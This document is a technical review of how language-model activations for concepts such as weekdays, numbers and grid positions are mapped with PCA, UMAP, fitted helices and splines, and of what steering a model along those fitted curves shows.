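In a very small data set, the sampling has the opposite effect. For the seven weekdays, s is 3.07 and c is 2.19, so the targets for the three kinds of link fall to 0.31, 0.14 and 0.07. Even with the same settings, UMAP in effect solves a different problem when it maps seven centroids than when it maps thousands of activations.

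Damrich and Hamprecht ran UMAP on 1,000 points in a flat ring with some width. The data were already two-dimensional, so UMAP had no dimensions to remove, and the initial layout placed the points in their correct positions. UMAP kept the loop but shrank its width almost to a line. It could similarly remove variation such as the intensity that Engels and colleagues saw in the radius of their circles, so a thin loop on a UMAP map is poor evidence that the activations lie on a thin loop.

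### The dispute over reading the maps

Most of the evidence on how far to trust UMAP comes from single-cell genomics, where each point is a cell and its coordinates are the activity levels of thousands of genes. *TopoMetry systematically learns and evaluates the latent geometry of single-cell data* describes the field's standard procedure as PCA, then a neighbour graph, then clustering and a UMAP map.

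Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that such maps do more harm than good in exploratory work. They listed each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data and on the map, and compared the two lists using the Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. The average distance was consistently above 0.7 for UMAP and t-SNE. At 0.7, the two lists share about 14 of the 30 cells. They also ranked the cell types by their distance from one another, and the rankings on the maps correlated with the original rankings at 0.4 or less.

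They also argue from theory that keeping all the distances among 10,000 cells accurate to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions. But this is a worst-case figure. The seven days of the week, placed on a circle, fit in two dimensions with no distortion, and activations near a simple manifold could need far fewer than 1,842.

Their test on the Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, is harder to dismiss because the true shape is known and two-dimensional. UMAP did not recover the sheet. Depending on the number of neighbours, it broke the roll into separate pieces and scrambled neighbouring points.

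In their best-known argument, Chari and Pachter compared UMAP and t-SNE with a map shaped like an elephant. They made it with Picasso, a network they trained to arrange cells into any chosen outline while roughly preserving the distances between them. The elephant-shaped map kept the distances between cell types and the spread within each type about as well as UMAP and t-SNE did. They concluded that the shapes on such maps are arbitrary.

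Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but rejected the conclusion. Both measures concern distances, which UMAP and t-SNE are not designed to preserve, and a two-dimensional PCA plot scored better on both than all the other maps. They also added measures of neighbourhoods and groups. On the UMAP and t-SNE maps, more than 90% of a cell's neighbours were of its own type, compared with under 62% for PCA and the elephant. UMAP and t-SNE also kept more than 15% of each cell's ten original neighbours, while PCA and the elephant kept under 5%.

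The cell types in these data came from clustering, which might favour maps that show clusters. Chari and Pachter also point out that common software passes the same neighbour graph to the clustering algorithm and to UMAP, so agreement between the two is not independent evidence. Lause and colleagues checked for this bias with simulated cells of known type and got the same result.

Lause and colleagues agree with UMAP's critics that the maps distort distances. They advise against using the maps for quantitative analysis and want any finding checked in the original space. In their own results, every map kept less than 40% of the original neighbours. They defend UMAP as a source of hypotheses, mainly about groups, and their evidence for that use is good. UMAP helps less with the geometry of activations, because questions such as whether the months form a ring are about order and spacing, which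 depend on distances.

### Maps of activations and features

UMAP is at its strongest when showing groups, and some maps of neural networks contain them. Sainburg, McInnes and Gentner (2020), in *Parametric UMAP embeddings for representation and semi-supervised learning*, mapped the last-layer activations of networks trained to classify images. For CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to category, but the map of activations showed clear groups. These groups mostly matched the network's predictions, including its mistakes. When Sainburg and colleagues used the same neighbour graph as an extra training signal, accuracy barely improved unless they also altered the training images. The graph seems to have contained little that the network had not already learned.

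Other maps show learned features instead of activations. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* presents an interactive UMAP map in which each point is one feature of a sparse autoencoder. Features for biomedical knowledge, programming, physics and the sounds of words form clusters, while those for special formatting tokens sit apart from the main group. Goodfire suggests that the formatting features may be isolated because their magnitude is large. Magnitude alone can't explain the isolation, because UMAP rescales distances around every point. The features would also have to be mostly one another's nearest neighbours.

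In the same work, a user can steer the model by finding a feature on the map and setting its value in the autoencoder. Raising one feature's value made the model describe the Andromeda galaxy in the voice of a pirate, and at high strengths all its factual claims were wrong. The edit did not use the feature's position on the map, so the experiment does not test UMAP as a featurizer.

### Editing through a map

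An interchange intervention has to encode new activations, but standard UMAP finds positions only for the activations in its training set. The software can place new activations based on their neighbours in that set, but the result may be misleading. When Chari and Pachter put uniformly random points through a map fitted to cells, the points took on the structure of the cell data. An edited activation could therefore land in the middle of a cluster on the map while being far from the activation manifold.

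Getting from edited coordinates back to an activation is harder, because standard UMAP has no exact decoder. There are three approximate ones.

**The inverse transform.** The software divides the map into triangles with fitted points at the corners (a Delaunay triangulation). It finds the triangle that contains the new coordinates, takes a weighted average of the activations at its corners, and adjusts the average so that its similarities match those on the map. Before that adjustment, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday decodes to (0.811, 0.391), which is fairly close to the circle, at 0.90 of its radius. But averaging a yes activation and a no activation gives a third coordinate of zero, a value that never occurs, so the edit needs the base's remainder to restore the fact. Sainburg and colleagues left this decoder out of their tests with 64 map dimensions because the triangulation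 scales badly.

**Nearest neighbours.** This decoder returns the stored activation whose map position is closest to the new coordinates. The result is always a real activation, so it can't be off-manifold, but a steering path becomes a series of jumps. The remainder causes a more serious problem. If base and source both belong to the fitted set and have separate positions on the map, D(z_b) is h_b and D(z_s) is h_s. The base then has no remainder, and the edit reduces to

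h* = h_s + h_b − h_b = h_s

This replaces the whole activation. In the weekday example, replacing a Monday activation with the fact set to yes with a Thursday activation with the fact set to no would change both the day and the fact. If the test scored only the day, interchange-intervention accuracy could still be high, and an elephant-shaped map would get the same score.

Storing one centroid per day solves this problem. The edit becomes h* = h_b + c_s − c_b, where c_b and c_s are the centroids of the base and source days, and it leaves the fact unchanged. But a table of seven labelled centroids would give the same edit without any map.

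**A trained decoder.** Parametric UMAP, introduced by Sainburg and colleagues, trains a neural network to compute the map coordinates, so it can encode new activations directly. A second network, the decoder, learns to reconstruct the original data from the coordinates, and the two can train together. With two coordinates, the decoder usually reconstructed images and other data better than the inverse transform, which did better than PCA. With 64 coordinates, the jointly trained networks reconstructed data about as well as ordinary autoencoders, which train only to reconstruct their input. Decoding was also orders of magnitude faster than the inverse transform.

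A trained decoder leaves a remainder, the difference between an activation and its reconstruction, which the experimenter can add back after an edit. With a curved featurizer, the remainder can point in the wrong direction at the new location. Suppose an encoder returns the angle of an activation, a decoder returns the matching point on the unit circle, and a Monday activation lies slightly outside the circle at (1.2, 0). Its remainder, (0.2, 0), points outwards at Monday. If the experimenter changes the angle to Thursday's 154 degrees and adds back the same remainder, it points inwards and the result is (−0.701, 0.434). The radius drops from 1.2 to 0.82 and the angle becomes 148 degrees. Adding the remainder has changed the edited coordinate, which never happens with PCA.

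Sainburg and colleagues edited pictures of faces by changing their UMAP coordinates. They fitted a direction on the map for each of 40 attributes, such as wearing glasses, added it to a face's coordinates, and decoded the result. The glasses appeared or disappeared as intended, which shows that such a decoder can produce sensible images from edited coordinates. However, they judged the edits only by the decoded pictures. A causal experiment would also need to feed edited activations back into a model and check whether its answers change.

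Even with a good decoder, the experimenter has to choose a path. If the days form a ring on the map, a straight path cuts across the middle, as it does in the PCA plane, and the decoder had no training examples there. A one-dimensional map would avoid the middle, but it would have to cut the ring somewhere. To follow the ring, the experimenter needs a curve through the days and a coordinate that measures progress along it, which UMAP doesn't provide.

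## Splines and other curves fitted through activations

Unlike PCA and UMAP, a fitted curve provides a coordinate that measures progress along the curve and a decoder that always returns a point on it. If the experimenter has a plausible formula for the curve in advance, they only have to estimate its coefficients. Otherwise, they usually fit a spline through averages of the activations.

### Numbers on a helix

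Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted a formula to model activations for the numbers from 0 to 99. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which add two such numbers correctly 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time, respectively. In GPT-J, the first principal component of the activations rises almost linearly with the number, and a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves, shows peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100, partly because that component was strong and partly because our number system is base ten.

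A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix. Their "generalised helix" combines four circles with one line:

h_a = C·B(a), where B(a) lists a itself and, for each period T, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T)

With four periods, B(a) has nine entries, but one is always zero because the sine with period 2 is zero at every whole number. To find the matrix C, the method reduces the activations to 100 principal components, fits a linear regression, and converts the result back to the full activation space.

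To test the fit, they take a prompt a+b that the model answers correctly and replace a with another number. They run the altered prompt, overwrite the activation at the first number with the fitted value for the original a, and measure how much the logit of the original answer rises, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts. For comparison, they patch in the real activation, its first nine principal components, the circles without the line, and a polynomial of degree nine. The table gives the results for GPT-J at each method's best layer. The second column gives the logit increase from patching in the real activation, and the others give each method's effect as a percentage of that increase.

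| Task | Real activation (rise in logit) | PCA | Helix | Circles | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 74% | 86% | 82% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 83% | 95% | 88% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 96% | 83% | 78% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 85% | 66% | 62% | 62% |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 102% | 113% | 114% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 71% | 68% | 65% | 44% |

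On addition, the helix recovers 86% of the real activation's effect and PCA recovers 74%. PCA does better on division, multiplication and the equation, so Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that numbers may have further structure that the helix doesn't capture. The helix also has an advantage in this comparison because its regression is given the number each activation stands for, and PCA isn't.

The controls make it unlikely that the helix fits well only because a formula with nine terms can fit almost anything. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still beat PCA on addition when used to patch activations for the other 20%. A helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no causal effect. In another test, a line and a single circle of period 100 were fitted to all the numbers except those ending in 3. When the omitted numbers were projected into the fitted space, each landed roughly where it should,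 with 93 between 89 and 95. This is good evidence that the curve also describes numbers it was not fitted to.

The choice of periods is less certain. The peak at period 2 disappears if the Fourier transform covers 361 numbers instead of 360, although the later patching experiments support that period. The first component also jumps at 100, so the formula may not extend to three-digit numbers. It may not apply to other models either. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that, in models trained on addition from scratch, the tokenizer determines whether such waves appear. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) avoids choosing the functions by hand. The method learns which functions of a concept a linear map can predict from the activations, then finds the directions that encode them. It still needs labels.

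### Building a spline through centroids

Most concepts don't come with a formula. The spline featurizer of Wurgaft and colleagues needs only a list of values and some idea of how they are arranged:

1. Run every prompt of a task and record the activation at the last token. They use layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, where they expect the model to have finished computing the concept.
2. Reduce the activations to 64 principal components.
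3. Average the activations that share a correct answer into centroids.
4. Give each centroid an intrinsic coordinate u.
5. Fit a smooth curve s(u) that passes through every centroid at its coordinate.

| Task | Prompts | Centroids | Source of the coordinate | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 49 | 7 | Angle in the first two components | Periodic |
| Months | 84 | 12 | Angle in the first two components | Periodic |
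| Letters | 48 | 24 | Rank order | Natural |
| Ages | 909 | 91 | Rank order | Natural |

Some of these averages use very little data, with seven prompts for each weekday centroid and only two for each letter centroid. The reduction to 64 components keeps all the variation among the 49 weekday prompts, because 49 activations can differ from their mean in at most 48 independent directions.

A cubic spline is a chain of cubic polynomials, one for each gap between neighbouring coordinates. Adjacent polynomials have the same value, slope and second derivative at the knot where they meet, so the curve has no corners. Each principal component has its own spline, and all the splines are functions of the same coordinate u.

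These rules leave an open curve two equations short. The 24 letters need 23 cubics with four coefficients each, or 92 unknowns. Passing through the letters gives 46 equations, and matching slopes and second derivatives at the 22 inner knots gives another 44. End conditions supply the last two. A natural spline sets the second derivative to zero at both ends, so the curve straightens out as it reaches C and Z, the first and last letters in the task. A periodic spline instead joins the last cubic to the first as smoothly as at any other knot, so the curve continues from Sunday to Monday. For seven days this gives 28 equations for 28 unknowns.

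### Where the coordinates come from

For letters and ages, the coordinate is the position in the sequence. For weekdays and months, Wurgaft and colleagues use θ = atan2(PC2, PC1), the angle of each centroid in the plane of the first two principal components. The order of the days therefore comes from the activations instead of the calendar, although averaging activations into centroids still requires a label for each prompt.

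The angle is useful only if the loop lies in the first two components. When Gupta and colleagues gave Llama prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}", the first component followed the hour and the weekday ring lay in the second and third. Averaging over the hours would leave every day near zero on the first component. The angles would then bunch around 90° and −90°, giving several days almost the same coordinate. Gupta and colleagues avoid this by spacing the days evenly in calendar order, with day k at u = k/7.

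### The spline on the weekday circle

Take the seven days on the unit circle and let h = 2π/7 ≈ 0.898 be the angle between neighbours. By symmetry, the second derivative of the periodic spline points towards the centre at every day and always has the same length m. Matching the slopes at the knots requires

m(4 + 2 cos h)/6 = (2 − 2 cos h)/h²

which gives m = 1.069. On a true circle it would be 1. Midway between two neighbouring days, the distance from the centre is

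cos(h/2) × (1 + mh²/8) = 0.901 × 1.108 = 0.998

The midpoint of a straight segment between the same two days is cos(h/2) = 0.901 from the centre, so the segment misses the circle by about 10%, compared with 0.2% for the spline. From Monday to Thursday, the midpoint along the spline is also 0.998 from the centre, compared with 0.22 on the straight path.

Most of the improvement comes from passing through the days in between, which a chain of straight segments also does. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) uses such chains for continuous concepts like temperature and colour. The method sorts activations into 5 to 10 bins by label, averages each bin in a PCA space that keeps 90% of the variance, and places evenly spaced points on the lines between consecutive averages. A spline adds less as the number of averages grows. For example, with twelve months evenly spaced on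 a circle, the midpoint of each segment is at 0.966 times the circle's radius.

### Surfaces

Some concepts need two coordinates. Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama random walks of 2,048 words over each of two graphs, a 5 × 5 grid and a 9 × 9 cylinder. The nodes were arbitrary nouns such as "film" and "rain", so the model could learn which nouns were neighbours only from the prompt. Each node had its own centroid.

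They fitted these centroids with thin-plate splines, which take their name from a thin metal sheet bent to pass through fixed points. For a position u = (x, y) on the graph, each component of the surface is

f(u) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂y + Σ wᵢ φ(|u − uᵢ|), with φ(r) = r² log r

where uᵢ is the position of centroid i. Many surfaces pass through the same centroids. This one has the lowest bending energy, ∫|∇²f|², which adds up the squared second derivatives over the whole surface. A flat sheet has a bending energy of zero. The natural cubic spline minimises the same quantity in one dimension.

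The cylinder needs an adjustment because the function φ depends on distance in a flat plane. Columns at 0° and 320° are neighbours on the cylinder but 320° apart in the plane. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore copy every control point one full turn above and one full turn below its angle, which increases the number of points from 81 to 243. They also drop the term that is linear in the angle, since it would not return to its starting value after a full turn.

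Here the experimenter supplies the true positions on the graph as coordinates, and the fit finds the shape of that layout in activation space. For the grid, the shape is closer to half a sphere than to a flat sheet. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute the distortion to the random walk, which visits inner nodes more often than those at the edge.

### Decoding and encoding

The featurizer decodes a coordinate u by evaluating s(u), converting its 64 components back into a full activation, and adding the part of the base activation that lies outside those components. It discards the base activation's own values in the 64 components.

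In the weekday example, each centroid averages yes and no activations, so its third coordinate is zero. If the experimenter keeps all three components, moving a yes activation from Monday to Thursday gives (−0.901, 0.434, 0), which erases the yes/no fact. With only two components, the fact would stay in the remainder. In the real weekday task, the 64 components hold all the variation between prompts, so the decoded activation contains nothing specific to the base prompt. The model can still read that prompt at earlier token positions.

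Gupta and colleagues use a gentler edit. If c_b is the centroid of the base's own day, they compute

h* = h_b + s(u) − c_b

This keeps the base's deviation from its centroid. In the example, the result is (−0.901, 0.434, 0.1), which preserves the fact. When u is the coordinate of a day, this swaps centroids just as in the UMAP section, so the spline adds only the points between centroids.

Encoding is harder, because almost no real activation lies exactly on the curve. To steer between centroids, Wurgaft and colleagues need the inverse of s only at the centroids themselves, whose coordinates they have already assigned. An interchange intervention on individual activations would also need a rule for assigning coordinates to activations that aren't centroids. The rule could choose the nearest point on the curve, but at the centre of a circle every point is equally near, and close to the centre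 a tiny change in the activation can move the coordinate to the opposite side. Assigning the coordinate from the label of the correct answer avoids this problem but allows only seven values.

Gupta and colleagues extend the decoder to points off the curve by adding a radius r. They decode to μ + r(s(u) − μ), where μ is the mean of the seven centroids. This gives the centre at r = 0 and the fitted curve at r = 1. The extended decoder covers the inside and outside of the loop, but not the thousands of other directions in activation space.

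The helix has a simpler encoder, which multiplies any activation by the pseudoinverse of C to get nine values. There may be no number a for which B(a) equals those values.

### The analyst's part in the fit

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) point out in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* that the analyst has to supply labelled centroids, their order, and the choice between an open and a closed curve before fitting such a spline. They propose a method that doesn't need a label for each prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues also acknowledge that they relied on knowing how the values of each concept relate to one another, and that an unsupervised method would apply more widely.

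The activations for a concept can have a different shape from the concept itself. In another experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues trained a network to predict video frames of a car driving in a valley. The car's position runs along a line, from a wall at one end to a goal near the other. They divided the positions into 100 bins and fitted a smoothing spline, which can miss the averages slightly to keep the curve smooth. In a plot of the first three components, the curve closed on itself instead of staying open like the line of positions, because the network gives the wall and the goal similar activations.

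An interpolating spline passes through its centroids whatever order they are given in, so passing through them is no evidence that the order is right. For example, a periodic spline fitted to the weekday circle in the order Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday still passes through all seven centroids exactly. It goes round twice and stays fairly close to the circle: midway between consecutive centroids in this order, its radius is 0.945 times the circle's.

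The order of the centroids therefore has to be tested separately. For every curve they fitted, Gupta and colleagues looked for the shortest closed tour through the seven centroids and confirmed that it follows calendar order. In the weekday example, joining the centroids with straight lines in calendar order gives a total length of 6.1, compared with 10.9 for joining every second day.

Leaving out a centroid would be a stricter test, similar to Kantamneni and Tegmark's test on held-out numbers. In the weekday example, a periodic spline through six days misses the seventh by 0.045, while a straight segment across the gap misses it by 0.377. The missing day's coordinate has to come from the calendar, because computing it from the day's own activation would reveal part of the answer. Even this test would show only that the days are regularly arranged, not what lies between them.

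### What averaging hides

A centroid doesn't show how far its activations spread. Gupta and colleagues collected 16-token excerpts of web text that end in a weekday, and measured the activations of 32,799 of them in the plane of the ring. An activation was typically 0.65 of the ring's radius from its own day's centroid. Neighbouring centroids were only 0.90 of the radius apart, so the days overlap heavily.

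Most of this spread came from the context. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the final weekday of each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions, the spread fell to 0.23. The preceding text mostly shifts the whole ring without turning it, so a spline fitted to one set of prompts may be in the wrong place for another. Adding s(u) − c_b to the activation keeps this shift, but placing the activation directly on the curve can remove it.

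Averaging can also hide a dimension of a concept's geometry. Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the weekday task in the larger Llama 3.1 70B and computed separate centroids for additions of 1–5, 6–10, 11–15 and 16–20 days. These centroids formed a series of circles that together resemble a curved cylinder, whereas a single centroid per day would have produced only one circle. The model's answers are less certain for larger additions, so the extra dimension may track uncertainty.

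### Between the centroids

The most serious objection to the weekday spline is that ordinary inputs may not produce activations on the arcs between days, which make up nearly all of the curve. If the arcs represent intermediate values, some ordinary input should produce activations there. Gupta and colleagues found that 99.8% of the variation between average activations for different hours lies outside the weekday plane, so time of day, which seemed a natural candidate, does not appear to be such an input.

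They also tested prompts that express uncertainty, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the wording became more balanced between the two days, the activations at the final full stop moved towards the centre along one day's direction, rather than around the ring towards the other day. For an even split, the average radius was 21–27% smaller than for a definite statement, while the distance from the nearest day's direction hardly changed (0.19 of a day's spacing compared with 0.22). Some natural activations therefore lie inside the loop, so being off the fitted spline is not enough to make an activation unnatural.

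Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states arranged in a circle than like a continuous ring. They tested only weekdays, and they note that a concept with seven values is especially likely to look discrete, so colour or temperature may be different. The results on held-out numbers in the helix experiments are more encouraging for a continuous curve, but those are whole numbers, so they don't show that the model represents fractional values such as 7.5.

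*Single Token Geometry 04*, a blog post that promotes an alternative theory, argues that Wurgaft and colleagues define "manifold" too loosely and that their spline only traces observed activations. The post gives little support for its own theory, but the criticism is partly right, since fitting a curve through seven points can't establish that the model has a smooth manifold. Goodfire's summary of the same work, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, describes the procedure more modestly, saying that the activations form seven clusters in a circle and that the researchers model this structure by fitting a one-dimensional manifold.

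Oozeer and colleagues claim that a low-dimensional approximation can be useful, and that interventions which follow it change the output more smoothly than interventions which ignore it. This can be tested by moving a model's activations along the curve and observing its output. The same test cannot show whether a true smooth manifold exists, and they explicitly decline to claim that one does. They describe their data, a few hundred facts per task in about 21 paraphrases each, as finite and clustered.

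## What happens when a model is moved along a fitted curve

Wurgaft and colleagues moved the layer-28 activations of Llama 3.1 8B along the splines they had fitted for four addition tasks (weekdays, months, letters and ages) and recorded how the output changed.

For each task, they took up to 50 pairs of values, such as Tuesday and Friday, and moved the activation from the first value's centroid to the second's in 50 steps, once along the spline and once along a straight line. They used the same 16 prompts for every pair, drawn at random from the task, so the correct answers varied from prompt to prompt.

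### A curve through the outputs

To judge whether the outputs along a path look natural, Wurgaft and colleagues needed a description of the outputs the model gives without intervention. They fitted a second spline for this purpose, the behaviour curve:

1. For each prompt, add up the probabilities of all spellings of an answer, such as "Monday" and "monday", and collect every other token under "other".
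2. Average these distributions over all prompts that share a correct answer.
3. Take the square root of each probability. The squares of the results sum to one, so every average becomes a point on a sphere of radius one.
4. Lay a flat plane against the sphere at the centre of these points, and map each point onto it, keeping its direction and its distance along the sphere from the point of contact.
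5. Fit a spline through the mapped points, of the same type as for the task's activations.
6. To read a distribution off the curve, map a point back onto the sphere and square its entries.

The square roots give a convenient measure of how different two distributions p and q are. The straight-line distance between their square roots, divided by √2, is the Hellinger distance:

d_H(p, q) = |√p − √q| / √2

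The Hellinger distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Suppose the model always gives the correct day a probability of 0.8 and each neighbouring day 0.1. The outputs for Monday and Tuesday are then 0.66 apart, those for Monday and Wednesday 0.95, and those for Monday and Thursday 1. The outputs form a ring only because the model gives some probability to the neighbouring days. If it always gave the correct day a probability of 1, all seven outputs would be equally far apart.

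The example also shows why the fit needs the flat plane. Halfway along the straight line between the square roots for Monday and Tuesday, the squares add up to 0.78 instead of one, so that point isn't a valid distribution. Mapping points on the plane back onto the sphere guarantees that their squares add up to one.

### Distances along the two curves

Before intervening, Wurgaft and colleagues checked whether values that are far apart along the activation curve are also far apart along the behaviour curve. The table gives the correlation between these distances, and the same correlation when straight lines replace the activation curve. It includes the grid and the cylinder of nouns, where both fits are surfaces, and the network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley.

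| Task | Along the activation curve or surface | Along straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 9 × 9 cylinder | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Car position | 0.99 | 0.06 |

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the two curves are approximately isometric, meaning that distances on one are proportional to distances on the other. The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because distances along a curve add up, so two curves that pass through the same items in the same order will have highly correlated distances almost automatically. For example, suppose the gaps between neighbouring letters are 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on along one curve, and 2, 1, 2, 1 and so on along the other. Every short gap on one curve is then a long gap on the other, yet the distances between all pairs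 of the 24 letters still correlate at 0.996.

Straight-line distances don't add up in this way, which puts them at a disadvantage. The low value for ages still shows that the activations bend sharply, because the straight-line distance between two ages poorly predicts how many years separate them. The evidence that the model uses the curve has to come from the interventions.

### Steering along the curve

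Probability moved steadily from one value to the next along the spline, for instance from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between values that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens together had more probability than any single answer. In the weekday case, Goodfire says the tokens predicted there weren't even days of the week.

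Wurgaft and colleagues summarise each path with a single number, its naturalness energy. If γ(t) is the output distribution at step t, they find the distribution q on the behaviour curve that is closest to it and add up the distances over the 50 steps:

E = Σₜ min_q [−log Σᵢ √(γᵢ(t) qᵢ)]

The quantity in brackets is the Bhattacharyya distance, which equals −log(1 − d_H²). It is zero when γ(t) lies on the curve, so a lower energy means more natural outputs.

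| Task | Energy along the spline | Energy along the straight line | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 2.7 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 2.9 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 2.6 |

The differences are far larger than the standard errors, but the weekday energies are small in absolute terms, even for the straight line. In the invented example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, a single step whose output mixes Monday's and Thursday's distributions equally adds about 0.34 to the energy. The spline's total over all 50 steps is no more than that, and the straight line's total is less than three times that. Most of the straight path between two days therefore gives fairly natural outputs, with a short unnatural stretch. For ages, steps on the straight path average a Hellinger distance of about 0.49 from the behaviour curve, compared with 0.31 on the spline,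 so both paths are well away from it.

The energy also does not measure whether a path moves through the days in order, or whether it moves at all. A path that jumped straight from Monday to Thursday with no mixed outputs in between would have nearly zero energy, and so would a path that never left Monday. The order of the transitions has to be checked separately, which Wurgaft and colleagues do mainly by plotting example paths.

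"Natural" has a narrow meaning here as well. The behaviour curve passes through the average outputs for the seven days of the week and is interpolated between them, so a blend of Monday and Tuesday counts as natural even if no ordinary prompt produces it. Gupta and colleagues' doubts about the arcs between the days apply to this curve too.

### Searching for activations that give natural outputs

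Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, choosing 20 points along the behaviour curve and searching for activations that would make the model produce the outputs at those points. If the model's behaviour depends on the activation curve, the search should find a path close to that curve, even though the curve isn't used in the search.

The search represents a path as ten control points joined by a cubic spline. The points start on the straight line between the two centroids. The search then adjusts them to reduce the squared Hellinger distance between the model's outputs and the targets, averaged over 16 prompts whose correct answer is the starting value. It can change only the first 32 principal components, so the other 32 components of the fitted subspace, and everything outside that subspace, keep their values from the base prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues call the result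 the pullback path.

Each path's score is R² = 1 − (squared distances from the path's points to the spline path) / (squared distances from the path's points to their own mean), so a path that lies on the spline scores 1. The pullback paths averaged 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages. The straight lines scored 0.42, 0.32, 0.23 and 0.24, in the same order.

Short paths raise these averages. On the perfect weekday circle, a straight line from Monday to Tuesday would score about 0.9, and one from Monday to Thursday about 0.2. The measure can also give high scores to paths that differ, because it first projects both paths onto the directions that hold 99% of the spline path's variance. In the weekday example these are the first two coordinates, so a pullback path could move any distance along the third and still score 1.

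The search can wander like this because many activations can give the same output. The probabilities for the seven days and "other" sum to one, so only seven of the eight can vary freely, while the search has 32 coordinates to adjust. Months and letters also have fewer free numbers than coordinates, with 12 and 24. The endpoint therefore depends on where the search starts and on any penalties. The result is more convincing because the search started on the straight line and still moved towards the spline.

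The penalties work in the other direction. For months, letters and ages, Wurgaft and colleagues penalised activations whose length differed from a steady interpolation between the lengths of the two centroids, because the search otherwise drifted towards unusually long activations. If the lengths are distances from the average activation, as is usual with principal components, this penalty also keeps the path out of the middle of a ring and so pushes it towards the curve. But the penalty weights were small, and the weekday search scored about as well as months and letters without it. The search for ages had only 32 coordinates to match 91 free output numbers, so an exact match may not exist, which could partly explain the lower score.

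Wurgaft and colleagues relate the three kinds of path by treating each as the shortest route under a different measure of length. The straight line is shortest if every direction and every region of activation space counts equally. The pullback path is shortest if the length of a step is how far it moves the output. For the spline, they propose multiplying squared length by

1 / (αe^(−E(h)) + β)

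where e^(−E(h)) stands for how densely natural activations occur around h, and α and β are positive constants. Travel is then cheap where natural activations are common and expensive where they are rare. This is an interpretation of the spline and not how they computed it. Their language-model experiments interpolate between centroids and never estimate a density. For seven separate clusters with little between them, it isn't obvious that the cheapest route would follow the arcs.

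### Two coordinates at once

In the grid and cylinder tasks, random walks that could not turn back on themselves helped the model learn which nouns are neighbours. On the cylinder, the model gave more than 80% of its next-word probability to valid neighbours. Wurgaft and colleagues steered the model between nodes of each graph and averaged the outputs over five prompts.

Moving along one coordinate of the fitted surface changed the predicted position along that coordinate and left the other coordinate almost unchanged. On the grid, a vertical path moved the prediction through the rows of a single column. Along straight paths, the prediction jumped between the two end positions. This result matters because the grid layout can't come from how often the nouns occur together in the training data, which is one explanation for the rings of weekdays and months. But the experimenters supplied the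 grid positions when they fitted the surface, so they didn't have to find the two coordinates from the model's activations alone.

The second coordinate can also be the certainty of the model's output. In Llama 3.1 70B, Wurgaft and colleagues found separate weekday circles for small and large additions. When they steered around each circle, the days still changed in order, but the outputs were less certain on the circles for larger additions.

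### The car in the valley

The car network receives the previous frame and an action (push left, push right or do nothing). Its encoder turns each frame into 64 numbers, which Wurgaft and colleagues steered in 20 steps from a car position of −0.4 to 0.4. The decoded frames showed the car moving smoothly up the hill when the steering followed the spline. When it followed the straight line, the car became blurred or seemed to be in several places, then jumped to the end.

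The correlation of 0.99 for this network is partly built in. The network's output is an image and not a probability for each position, so Wurgaft and colleagues had to define the "behaviour" themselves. They computed it as

p_b = softmax(−|v − μ_b| / 0.5)

where v is the encoder's activation, the points μ_b lie along the fitted activation curve, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The behaviour is therefore a function of the distances from an activation to the very curve under test, and no later part of the network affects it. The reverse search has the same problem. It brought paths to an average distance of 0.29 from the curve, compared with 2.22 for the straight line, but its targets already contained the location of the curve.

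The decoded frames are better evidence. They are different from the frames in Goodfire's interactive demo of the car, which blend the 20 nearest stored frames. Blur in the demo means that a point is far from any stored activation, and it would appear regardless of what the network predicted.

The car example also shows that a linear probe can read a value accurately even when moving the activations in a straight line doesn't steer it well. A probe on the encoder's activations predicted the car's position with an R² of about 0.95, but the straight path between two positions passed through activations that decoded to incoherent images.

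### Unequal replacement

The comparison between the spline and straight paths has a flaw. On the spline path, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the base prompt's activation. On the straight path, they replaced the whole activation with a point between two centroids, which also replaced the rest with an average. Part of the difference in energy could come from how they treated the rest of the activation rather than from the shape of the path.

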